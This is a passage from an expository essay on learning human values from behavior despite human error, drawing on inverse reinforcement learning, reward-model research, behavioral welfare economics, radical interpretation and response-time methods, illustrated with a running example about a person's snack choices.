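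A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. In the kitchen, for example, colleagues might usually finish the fruit before Maya arrives. An assistant that thinks the bowl is always full will conclude that she prefers cake to fruit, when cake was the only thing left.

### Can a nearly correct model still be disastrous?

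The assistant ordered the wrong snack only when the discount factor it assumed for Maya was far from her true one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a much smaller error could do as much damage. They measured the error with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

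Their first result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a steering wheel. For any recorded behavior and any model of human choices, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose values the learner gets very wrong. The squared error in the inferred values is more than half of the largest possible.

The proof tailors this person to the data. Suppose Maya can pour any amount of milk up to a full cup, and the learner has seen her pour exactly 0.9 cups. It infers that she likes a lot of milk. But a person who likes almost none could follow the model closely, except that their probability density is a billion times higher than the model's in an interval a trillionth of a cup wide around 0.9 cups. They would pour an amount in that interval about once in a thousand times, so the KL divergence from the model is only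 about 0.02. Yet 0.9 cups is the amount they are most likely to pour, and after observing it the learner wrongly infers that they like a lot of milk.

Nobody has a reason to expect such a person, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial. Their second result excludes it by assuming that the probability of each action responds smoothly to the person's values, in a technical sense called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

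expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model

where c measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve as the values change. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. The assumption covers many natural biases but not all behavior, and Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that violates it.

They also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. The bound is proportional to the error, but it can be very loose. For the most impatient Maya in the table, the bound is 71, while the actual divergence is 0.30. The bound supports the general claim that better models help, but a developer couldn't use it to tell whether a particular model was good enough.

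More importantly, the theorem assumes that a learner with the right model could identify the reward function. In Maya's case, this holds only because the assistant already knows the penalty for sluggishness. The theorem bounds the harm from a slightly wrong planner but doesn't address ambiguities such as potential shaping.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with recordings of 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often failed to account for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location from this behavior. Its estimates improved steadily, with no sign of sudden failure, as the researchers shifted its model of the players from near-perfect play toward a model trained on the recordings. Little other evidence comes from real people, but the "value" inferred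 here was a single number, the pad's location, which the researchers already knew.

### People who are still learning

Even an accurate model of someone's errors can go out of date as they gain experience. A learner can handle this in the case Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, where a noisily rational person's estimates of what they like converge on the truth.

Suppose someone explores two film genres at random for their first 100 films, then chooses thrillers 88% of the time. With β = 1, the later rate corresponds to a preference of 2. If the learner pools all the choices, the early exploration lowers its estimate to about 0.8 after 200 films, but the error shrinks with more data, and the estimate rises to about 1.7 after 1,000 films and nearly 2 after 10,000.

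This depends on the person eventually getting every estimate right. If they watch one bad documentary and avoid the genre from then on, they may never correct their estimate of it. The learner will treat the avoidance as an accurate judgment, and after 10,000 films it will be very confident that they dislike documentaries.

### When some differences are harder to notice

People's error rates can also vary from one comparison to the next. When evaluators choose each of two AI answers about equally often, the usual methods infer that the answers are about equally good. Xing points out that one answer may be much better in a way that takes effort to notice, such as avoiding a subtle factual error.

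Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if most people are right about every pair. Xing's example has three items, which could be answers with true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose that evaluators easily see why B is better than C but struggle with the other two comparisons:

| Comparison | True gap | Attention (β) | How often the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
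| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| B against C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The standard method gives each answer a single score and assumes that evaluators pay equal attention to every comparison. If they compare each pair equally often, the method ranks the answers by their total share of wins. A's shares add up to 1.05 and B's to 1.10, so B ranks first, although A is the best answer and wins both of its comparisons. Collecting more votes makes this wrong ranking more likely.

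A developer can test for this problem by adding up the log-odds around a loop of comparisons. If each answer has a single score and attention is constant, the sum must be zero. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the model must be wrong. Xing ran this kind of test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found more inconsistency than chance would explain. Uneven attention could be the cause, but so could differences in taste.

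The test also misses some errors. If evaluators' preference for length adds a fixed amount to the score of each long answer, the log-odds still add up to zero around every loop. The model will fit the votes perfectly, but its estimates of the answers' value will include the bias toward length.

### Estimating values and reliability together

A learner could try to estimate people's reliability along with their values, instead of assuming it. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) do this for people who rate AI answers in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. Their method multiplies the difference in value between two answers by a reliability score, which depends on facts about the rater, such as age or expertise. A negative score means the rater tends to choose the worse answer.

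As with Maya's β and Δ, the choices alone determine only the product of reliability and value, so they can't rule out the twin. Liu and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by requiring part of the reliability formula to be known in advance. The unknown part must also be unable to reproduce the known part, or the ambiguity returns.

Suppose novices choose answer A over answer B 62% of the time and experts choose it 82% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 0.5 and 1.5. If the developer sets the novices' reliability to 1, A is better by 0.5 and the experts' reliability is 3. Setting the novices' reliability to −1 fits the data equally well, but makes B better by 0.5 and gives the experts a reliability of −3.

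Few people would choose −1, so the assumption seems harmless here, but it matters more when the groups disagree. If novices choose A 62% of the time and experts 38%, a developer who sets the novices' reliability to 1 will conclude that A is better and that the experts have a reliability of −1. A developer who sets the experts' reliability to 1 will conclude the opposite. The method can estimate how the groups differ, but the developer has decided in advance which group to trust.

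*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers a related problem in which opinions vary more about some answers than about others. Its model gives each answer an average value r and a spread s. Comparisons can't determine the overall scale, since doubling every r and every s leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper therefore adds two *anchors*, labels that record whether an answer is above a low quality threshold and whether it is above a high one.

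The two labels provide two equations for each answer. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time. In a normal distribution, these rates put the low threshold one spread below the average and the high threshold one spread above it. The distance between the thresholds is therefore two spreads, so the spread s is 0.5 and the average r is 0.5.

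Adding anchors improved results on four datasets in which people or AI judges often disagreed. But those datasets mostly lacked anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with existing reward models and AI judges. The anchors fix the scale, but they are only as good as the models that supplied them, whose developers had to make their own assumptions about human judgment.

Joint estimation can also cover several kinds of error at once. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied language models playing three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. They estimated each model's preferences along with its discounting, limited planning, tendency to repeat itself and random lapses. These joint estimates predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did,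 and estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others.

Good predictions don't show that the inferred values are right, so Abels and colleagues also compared their estimates with instructions they had given the models, such as to care about the environment. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, though how closely varied between models and games. A mismatch could mean that a model hadn't adopted its assigned priorities or that the assumed planner was wrong, and it may not be possible to tell which from the choices alone.

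## What could justify one assumption about human error over another?

A learner that models human error needs an assumption it can't infer from people's choices, such as that novices rate answers reliably, or that people's plans reveal more about their values than their taps on a screen do. A good enough psychologist or AI might discover such an assumption if it is a fact about people, but if it is a value judgment, someone has to make it.

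### Is the missing premise a fact or a value?

Armstrong and Mindermann treat their theorem as an instance of the *is-ought problem*. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts alone never imply what ought to be, so any such conclusion needs a further premise. In their version, the facts are a person's behavior, the "ought" is the person's reward function, and the further premise describes the planner. They make the same point with probabilities. To work out how well a reward function R explains a policy π, a learner has to average over planners:

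P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners p. Until someone supplies the starting probabilities P(p), the left side has no value.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) extends the argument to every method that learns values from data about people. A rater who picks one AI answer over another may be acting on an ethical commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misreading, or may be trying to influence future models. The record is the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that more records can't help, because what people chose doesn't establish what they ought to choose. Estimating people's utility function doesn't help either, Spizzirri argues, because assuming they have one is itself a normative commitment.

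Both arguments conflate the claim that Maya values health with the claim that somebody ought to promote her health. Hume's argument applies to the second. The first is about her psychology, much like the claim that she remembers her first day at work. Nobody could establish that memory from her behavior without assuming something about how memory works, but this doesn't make whether she remembers a moral question. Whether a rater misread an answer is likewise a fact about the rater. In the formula, P(p) describes how people are likely to think, and scientists routinely assign starting probabilities to unobserved facts. The formula therefore proves that a premise is missing, but not that the premise is a value judgment.

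An assistant does need a premise of the second sort, for instance that it should help Maya get what she values. But its developers can adopt that premise openly, without having to infer it from the snacks she chooses.

Even if we knew everything about a person's psychology, we would still need a value judgment to identify their values. Suppose psychologists know everything about Maya, including that she craves cake every afternoon, wishes she didn't, and would miss the craving if it went away. These facts don't settle which of her attitudes should count as her values, so two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether the craving is part of what she values or gets in the way of it. The same problem arose in a simpler form with Armstrong's button-pressing agent, whose complete algorithm was known.

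Spizzirri also responds to people who think an AI could find objective moral facts. Theories of those facts disagree radically, and nobody would know whether the AI had learned the facts or only the biases of the people it studied. A rule for settling conflicts between values is another value, so it needs its own justification. These replies seem strong against an AI meant to discover what is right, but weaker against one meant to discover what Maya wants. Researchers often don't say which they have in mind. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

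### Regret as the mark of a mistake

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. *Normative assumptions*, a later post in the series that began with Armstrong's button-presser, suggests regret as one of the main possible sources of these assumptions. When someone says "I shouldn't have done that," the listener assumes that the action was a mistake and that doing the opposite would have been closer to what the person wanted.

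With this premise, an observer can tell the twins from earlier apart, which no amount of snack data would allow. One twin loves fruit but gives in to temptation when alone, and the other loves cake but is embarrassed to eat it in front of colleagues. Suppose Maya eats cake alone and then tells a colleague she wishes she hadn't. If regret marks a mistake, she prefers fruit.

The embarrassed cake-lover, however, would say the same thing to her colleague, for the same reason she takes fruit when the colleague is in the kitchen, so the premise misreads the person it was supposed to identify. An observer could trust only regret that Maya expresses in private, say in a diary. But some people keep up appearances in their diaries, and others have learned to feel guilty about pleasures they would not give up. Each exception makes the premise more accurate but more complicated, and the list of exceptions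 is itself a theory of human error that needs justifying.

Regret seems to be useful evidence about values, but it would be a poor definition of them, because even sincere regret can mislead. If the forecast gives a 5% chance of rain, Maya can reasonably leave her umbrella at home and still regret it when she gets wet. *Normative assumptions* therefore puts more weight on regret about a decision ("why didn't I stop to think?") than on regret about its outcome. Regrets can also conflict. At forty Maya might regret eating the cake, and at eighty she might regret all the cake she refused. A few people regret whatever they do, so their regret carries no information about what they wanted.

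The same post offers a more general account of what people are doing when they call something a bias. Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day is allowed to matter. Behavior looks irrational when it changes for a reason that shouldn't matter, so that "rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter." The post imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment, in which people offer more for a product:

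- after hearing a high random number
- after a compliment from the seller, compared with an insult
- after a compliment or insult that the organizers will broadcast to the world, along with the offer

The price could change by the same amount in all three cases, but the post classes the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational and the second as somewhere in between. The cases differ in whether people regard the influence as something a person could care about. A commenter added that someone who enjoyed being swayed by random numbers might happily pay for the experience, so even the first case counts as a bias only because people don't enjoy that.

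It seems to be a fact that they aren't like that, and researchers could check it. The case of the compliment is harder to settle. Some people would say that paying more to a pleasant seller expresses a value, and others that the seller has manipulated the buyer. They could disagree about this even if they agreed about everything that went on in the buyer's head.

### Which choices should count?

Economists have the same problem when they try to judge whether a policy benefits people who choose inconsistently. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a solution that doesn't require guessing at hidden preferences. They suggest that choices can guide welfare judgments simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect a deeper objective. In their system, option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes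 chooses each, neither ranks above the other. They prove that this ranking has no cycles, and that every other ranking that never overrules a choice leaves more pairs unranked.

A user might tap gossip clips in the moment but pick history lectures when choosing for tomorrow. If both kinds of choice count, neither gossip nor lectures rank above the other. To rank them, an economist has to exclude one kind of choice. Some would exclude the taps because they think temptation distorts them, while others would exclude the plans because they think people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

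Letting the user decide between the two standpoints isn't neutral, because they would have to decide in advance, from the same detached standpoint from which they picked the lectures. Someone could ask for a further choice about whether to trust that decision, and so on without end. Following whichever choice is more common doesn't settle it either, because the answer depends on what the economist counts. The user could plan tomorrow's viewing at many earlier moments but watches it at only one, so counting those moments favors the plans. If the economist counts how often people actually face each kind of decision, the result may favor the taps.

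Bernheim and Rangel accept one reason for excluding a choice, which is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody infers from this that they want to be hit. On this account, a *mistake* is a choice that someone makes while misunderstanding the options and that contradicts the choices they make when they understand them. This definition fits the pedestrian but doesn't resolve the case of the user with the gossip clips, who may understand both options perfectly.

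### A table on which the approaches disagree

Other economists think that welfare analysis needs an explicit model of how people err. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, make a general case for using such models, while acknowledging that they raise problems of their own. A small example brings out the difference. Suppose Maya's kitchen sometimes has yogurt as well, and an observer has seen her choose from every combination:

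| What is on offer | What Maya takes |
|---|---|
| Cake and fruit | Cake |
| Fruit and yogurt | Fruit |
| Yogurt and cake | Yogurt |
| All three | Yogurt |

The first three rows form a cycle, so no fixed ranking explains them if Maya always notices everything. A caterer has to bring either cake or fruit and wants to know which is better for Maya.

If every row counts, Bernheim and Rangel's rule recommends cake, because she never takes fruit when cake is available. But suppose the cake comes in a large box that hides the fruit bowl, so she didn't see the fruit in the first and last rows. In the other two rows, she chose fruit over yogurt and yogurt over cake, so she likes fruit best and cake least, and the caterer should bring fruit.

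Bernheim and Rangel could respond by excluding the two rows in which the box hid the fruit. No remaining row would compare cake with fruit, so they would have to watch Maya choose with both visible. The explicit model gives an answer without that extra observation because it assumes that she has a consistent ranking behind her inconsistent choices.

But its answer depends on the story about the box. In another story, the cake and the yogurt are both in the fridge, and Maya opens the fridge only when she knows there is cake. She therefore misses the yogurt in the second row and sees everything in the other rows. Her ranking must then be yogurt, cake, fruit, and the caterer should bring cake. Both stories give her a single blind spot and fit all four rows.

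Explicit models generally have this difficulty. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) notes that Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives a coarse measure of welfare and that earlier work found it could conflict with a model of attention. But *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) observes that three well-known models of imperfect choice, including one of limited attention, generally fit the same data in more than one way, even with choices from every possible menu. Some models do better. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that an economist can identify what is better for people from their choices between two options as prices vary, but only if people are inattentive in one particular way.

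### Learning about errors from bets

An observer could find out which of the two stories about the kitchen is true by looking at where the yogurt is. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) want economists to get evidence about people's errors in a similar way. They start with choices where a person's preferences are obvious, infer the person's beliefs from those choices, and then use those beliefs to interpret choices where the preferences are not obvious.

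Suppose Maya bets on a fair coin. One bet pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, for an average of $105. Another pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, for an average of $102.50. Before seeing any flips, she takes the first. After seeing three heads in a row, she takes the second. If she only wants more money and values each dollar equally, she must now think the chance of tails is above 54%. After three tails, she makes the opposite error. She seems to believe the *gambler's fallacy*, that a side is "due" if it hasn't come up for a while.

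Next, again after three heads, Maya turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and chooses one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. If she knew the coin was fair, this would be hard to understand, since the bet she turned down pays more of both fruits on average. But if she thinks tails has a 70% chance, her choice makes sense as long as an orange is worth at least 1.8 times as much to her as an apple. The observer has therefore learned from her mistake that she likes oranges more. Bernheim and Rangel would discard the choice as a misunderstanding, even though it is the only evidence of which fruit she likes more.

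They accept in principle that an analyst who understood someone's thinking well enough could work out what options that person believed were available. But in 2008 they suspected that this was usually beyond economics, neuroscience and psychology. A more capable investigator might therefore do much more with Kőszegi and Rabin's method than economists could.

Even so, the method relies on premises that don't come from choices. It assumes that Maya wants more money, which rules out the reversed Maya who wants less and always errs. It also assumes that the value of money to her doesn't depend on how coins have landed. She could instead simply enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, call such preferences "wacky" and reject them because the gambler's fallacy explains her behavior in many other settings with one idea.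 Scientists usually justify hypotheses about things they can't observe in this way, and it seems a good reason here.

Kőszegi and Rabin add that theories of fully rational choice also depend on unobservable premises. Maya might take cake whenever it is in the kitchen and yet be happiest when the caterer brings only fruit, because then nothing tempts her. Asking her to choose between a kitchen with cake and one without might not reveal this, because she might always choose the one with cake to avoid admitting that she is weak. Someone who was never bothered by temptation would make the same choice. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore also relies on the premise that what is best for Maya when she chooses is still best when someone else chooses for her.

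The method is most reliable when the error is a false belief that an observer can compare with the truth. It is less reliable when a person's own attitudes conflict. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which Giordano and colleagues asked people addicted to heroin how much they would pay for a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those in withdrawal, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that people who aren't craving a drug underestimate how strong the craving will be. That is plausible, but the prices show only that the two groups can't both be right, and the people in withdrawal may have overestimated it.

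### Radical interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson considered a more extreme version of this problem, in which an interpreter tries to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. If the speaker says something whenever it rains, the interpreter might take it to mean "it's raining," but only by assuming that the speaker believes it is raining. The interpreter has to know what the speaker believes to work out what the words mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assigns beliefs and meanings together, in whatever way makes the speaker mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

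Beliefs and desires depend on each other in the same way when an interpreter tries to explain actions, such as Alice's call at the poker table. Davidson later adapted a method Frank Ramsey developed in the 1920s, which uses the gambles someone prefers to separate the strength of their beliefs from the strength of their desires. Kőszegi and Rabin's use of bets belongs to the same tradition. Ramsey's method assumes that the person is consistent, so it can't establish that they are.

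David Lewis, in a 1974 paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, supposed that an interpreter knows every physical fact about a person, Karl, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis required the interpreter's account to meet several conditions at once. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, called charity, is that they should be roughly those that someone with his history ought to have, by the interpreter's standards, allowing for errors his history would explain. In 1983, Lewis added that behavior alone fits absurd desires as well as sensible ones, such as the desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Charity rules out the absurd desires.

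Charity rules out many of the candidates that troubled Armstrong and Mindermann. A Maya who never takes what she prefers has no good reason for anything she does. A Maya whose only desire is to act exactly as she acts wants something we wouldn't expect anyone with her history to want. But charity gives us no basis for choosing between the Maya who gives in to temptation and the Maya who hides her tastes, because both have familiar desires and an understandable weakness.

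Charity may be only a way of discovering what someone wants, or it may be part of what makes it true that they want it. If it is only a method, it could be wrong. There might really be a Maya who wants the opposite of everything she pursues, and a charitable observer would misunderstand her completely. Lewis took his conditions to be more than a method. He said he was asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes and wants, not how anyone could find out. Davidson went further and held that a creature whose attitudes were mostly false or incoherent would have no beliefs or desires at all. On these views, the reversed Maya is a misdescription rather than a real possibility, so an assistant takes no risk by ignoring her.

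The constitutive view seems right about such extreme cases. It is hard to say what would make it true that someone wants fruit if they never seek it, enjoy it, miss it or plan for it. The view is less convincing for ordinary errors. People do hold false beliefs about particular things, and whether the cake box hid the fruit doesn't depend on which explanation makes Maya seem more reasonable. Awkwardly, the view also implies that when two accounts are equally charitable, there may be no fact about which is correct. And charity depends on the interpreter's own standards of what is reasonable. If Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, as in the study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, charitable interpreters from the two countries could reach different conclusions about the same person.

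### Doing without the split

Some critics think the search for the right assumption about human error starts from a false model of people. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes this model as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell causes all the errors, and economists try to work out what the inner agent would choose without it. The paper objects that the model assumes the inner agent is rational without explaining its psychology.

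An economist who thinks distance distorts Maya's choices in the kitchen will want to know what she would take if distance had no effect. But the plates must be at some distance from her, and her hunger, her mood and the smell of the cake affect her too. If the economist removes every such influence, there may be no preference left to find. Some economists look instead for the preferences people would endorse under better conditions, but that only helps if everyone agrees which conditions are better.

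The economist Robert Sugden has used this objection against most of behavioral welfare economics. Thoma (2021) calls the critique powerful and argues that the accounts it attacks are minimally plausible only if economists rethink why people's choices should guide welfare judgments. Bernheim and Rangel's approach is less vulnerable than most because they don't claim to find an inner agent, but they still have to decide which choices to leave out.

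*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) rejects the split more thoroughly. It proposes that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In effect, a person asks what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and answers from what they have absorbed from their culture. Listing the options, estimating the consequences and choosing the best is one such pattern. Economists and engineers learn it, and their colleagues enforce it, for example by rejecting a paper that breaks the rules or criticizing a manager who skips the cost-benefit analysis. On this view, being rational means meeting the standards of reasoning that one's community upholds.

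Their best example is a study by Harris and colleagues of bow makers among the Hadza, who live largely by hunting and gathering in Tanzania. The bows work well, and the Hadza get most of their meat with them. Yet expert makers were unaware of some of the trade-offs in the design, and most explained their choices as the Hadza way or as what the elders had taught them. An observer who assumed that each maker was maximizing a reward function would predict the bows fairly well but be wrong about how the makers think.

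On this theory, preferences result from the process rather than cause it. Someone who thinks "I'm the kind of person who likes rock music" is drawing a conclusion from memories and from the people around them. Leibo and colleagues therefore criticize IRL for assuming a fixed reward function, which can't describe a person who moves on from rock to electronic music. This criticism applies to the basic IRL methods. A learner can let the reward function change with time or company, but each added freedom enlarges the compatible set.

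They also argue that their theory is simpler, since it needs one mechanism where rational-choice theories need both a maximizer and a list of preferences. This is less persuasive, because the one mechanism is a network that contains most of a culture, and it is not obvious that specifying it takes less information than specifying a reward function. Their claim that the theory can reproduce everything rational-choice theories explain both helps and hurts their case, because behavior that fits both theories can't show that people lack the preferences rational-choice theories assume.

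If Leibo and colleagues are right, the premise about human error becomes a fact about society. Maya's eating cake is a mistake if it breaks the standards that people around her enforce, and an AI could learn those standards by observation, perhaps partly from what people write. But she belongs to more than one group. Her colleagues may tease her for eating cake, while her family thinks it rude to refuse a slice. Standards also change over time. Leibo and colleagues note that a model trained only on material from 1950 would learn very different norms about gender and authority than one trained on material from 2025. A woman in 1950 who wanted a career her neighbors disapproved of may have been mistaken by their standards, but an assistant that corrected her "mistake" would have been working against her.

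## Would speech, response times or brain data reveal more than choices do?

An assistant unsure whether the woman in 1950 was making a mistake could have asked her. What people say they want seems like better evidence than what they pick. They also hesitate over some choices more than others, and a lot happens in their brains between seeing a plate and reaching for it. A record of choices contains none of this, so a learner that also collected speech, response times and brain data might be able to rule out explanations that fit the choices equally well.

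### Statements are behavior too

Suppose Maya says, "I wish I ate less cake." To conclude that she would be better off with fruit, an assistant has to assume that she is sincere, that she is well informed, and that it has understood her correctly. But she may say it only because her colleagues say such things. She may wrongly believe that cake makes her sleepy in the afternoon. Or she may mean that she wishes cake were less tempting, and would be annoyed if someone took it away.

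Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also covers speech, because what Maya would say is part of her policy. For any explanation of her snack choices and her remark about cake, there is another that fits equally well but gives her the opposite values. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends the point to everything people have written. A learner could treat people as perfectly rational and their statements as *speech acts*, made for their effect, like a dishonest politician's. Even knowing every human's policy wouldn't rule out this interpretation.

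Asking people which statements are honest doesn't help either. *Normative assumptions* considers training a learner on a database of labeled lies and half-truths, and points out that the labels are also statements people make. If one group labels another group's statements, the learner uses the first group's biases to judge the second group's.

A very weak premise about how Maya's words relate to her welfare can let an assistant learn what is better for her. Suppose that when someone asks about her diet, she says she wishes she ate less cake 60% of the time if she would be better off with fruit, and 40% of the time if she wouldn't. An assistant that starts with even odds should put the chance that fruit is better for her at 60% after hearing her say it once. If it asks on 100 separate occasions and she says it on 60 of them, the odds in favor of fruit are about 3,300 to one. The premise has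 this effect because it gives the assistant a reason to expect different behavior in the two cases, which the snack record did not.

The calculation treats the 100 occasions as independent. If Maya learned as a child to feel guilty about cake, the same guilt may lie behind all 60 remarks, and the sixtieth adds little evidence beyond the first. The premise could also be wrong. If Maya is happy with her cake but says this 60% of the time out of politeness, she would produce the same record, and asking her again wouldn't reveal that she is happy.

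A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since biases often affect the two differently. For example, people seem to discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. Suppose Maya takes cake on 70% of days, but when someone asks her in the evening whether cake was the right choice, she says yes 40% of the time. If the logistic formula applies to both, her actions favor cake by 0.85 and her approval favors fruit by 0.41. The two differ by about 1.25, so at least one must be biased. The difference could come entirely from temptation in the kitchen, in which case she prefers fruit, or entirely from guilt in the evening, in which case she prefers cake. The commenter expected that developers would still have to label some biases, but perhaps fewer.

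Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which an algorithm needs only a few labels. An algorithm given the information that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational might infer roughly what a preference is. It could then use psychology papers and novels as information about people, and identify which passages are lies or exaggerations.

In the pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. This can happen because the brain reuses its parts. For instance, moral feelings about purity use some of the same processes as disgust. A few labeled examples of each would then not generalize well. An algorithm reading a paper on temptation would learn only that a psychologist had written it, not how to recognize biases in general. Armstrong stresses that a smarter algorithm would do no better in this scenario, because the categories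 are poorly defined.

### What hesitation can reveal

Response times could help with a different problem, the need to make assumptions about noise in people's choices. Economists who infer preferences from inconsistent choices usually assume something about this noise, such as that it is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) note in *Time Will Tell* that without any such assumption, how often someone chooses each option reveals nothing about what they prefer on average.

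Let v be how much better cake seems to Maya than fruit at the moment she chooses. She takes cake when v is positive, and her preference is the average of v. Suppose cake seems better by 1 on 70% of days and fruit seems better by 4 on the other 30%. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so she prefers fruit even though she usually takes cake. Such lopsided noise can arise naturally. In one of the paper's examples, a person whose attitude to risk varies chooses a sure payment over a gamble 60% of the time, although the gamble has the higher average utility.

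Response times help because people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger. If fruit seemed much better on the days when Maya took it, she should have taken it quickly. Let p be the share of days on which she takes cake, and let F_cake(t) and F_fruit(t) be the shares of her cake and fruit choices that take no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that she prefers cake, or is at least indifferent, if

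F_fruit(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F_cake(t) for every t

In other words, whatever deadline an observer sets, she has chosen cake at least as often as fruit within it. Here are two invented records of 100 days:

| Time taken | First record: cake | First record: fruit | Second record: cake | Second record: fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 second | 20 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Up to 2 seconds | 45 | 15 | 25 | 28 |
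| Any length of time | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

If cake also leads at every deadline in between, the first record reveals a preference for cake. The second record reveals no preference either way, because fruit leads at the early deadlines.

The proof uses a standard formula for an average:

average of v = ∫ [P(v > s) − P(v < −s)] ds, for s from 0 to infinity

Each deadline corresponds to a difference of some size s, because Maya meets the deadline only when the difference is at least that large. If cake leads at every deadline, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average isn't either. The observer doesn't need to know how much faster people respond as the difference grows. But the relationship between difference and response time has to be the same for both options, so the method could fail if, say, Maya needs longer to pick up a slice of cake than an apple.

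The condition is often met in practice. In an existing dataset, it revealed a preference in slightly more than 60% of cases where people had chosen inconsistently.

Response times can also help predict choices between options that a person has never compared. If Maya quickly picks cake over yogurt but hesitates before picking fruit over yogurt, she probably prefers cake to fruit. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report that a method based on this idea correctly predicted 81% of snack choices that were not in the data it used. On two datasets of choices between gambles, it predicted 76% and 72% correctly, while standard methods reached at most 60% and 59%. These predictions assume symmetric noise. The method had no advantage in predicting how often people would choose each option, for which it also assumed that the noise had the same shape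 for every pair of options.

### Response times and steady pulls

Response times don't remove the ambiguity created by the pull toward the nearer plate. The theorem assumes that noise averages out to zero, but a steady pull does not. The Maya who prefers fruit by 0.65 also feels a pull of 1.5 toward the nearer plate, which holds the cake. If the pull works by making the nearer snack seem better, v averages 0.85 for her, as it does for the cake-lover. With the same noise, the two make the same choices at the same speeds, so anyone using the method would conclude that both prefer cake. The method also assumes that people take whatever seems better to them, which rules out the Maya who works against herself.

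Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, show how to correct for a pull that an experimenter can reverse, such as the pull toward whichever food is nearer. They assume that someone who is truly indifferent is pulled equally strongly in either direction and takes equally long to choose the option they are pulled toward. The experimenter then looks for a time at which the share of people who have chosen fruit when fruit is nearer equals the share who have not chosen cake when cake is nearer. That share is the proportion who would choose fruit without any pull.

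In the kitchen, Maya takes cake on 70% of days when the cake is nearer and on 10% of days when the fruit is nearer. Averaging the two suggests that she would take cake on 40% of days if neither plate had an advantage. With enough data, the response-time method would give the correct figure for this Maya, 34%, without assuming that the noise in her choices follows a logistic distribution.

Benkert and colleagues tested the method on an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, who asked about 600 people whether they intended to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a screen with vaccination already selected, some saw one with no appointment selected, and some had to choose without a default:

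| | Share choosing to stay unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| No appointment as the default | 34.2% |
| Vaccination as the default | 30.3% |
| No default | 33.5% |
| Prediction for no default, from response times | 33.8% |
| Prediction from averaging the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Prediction from another published method | 31.5% |

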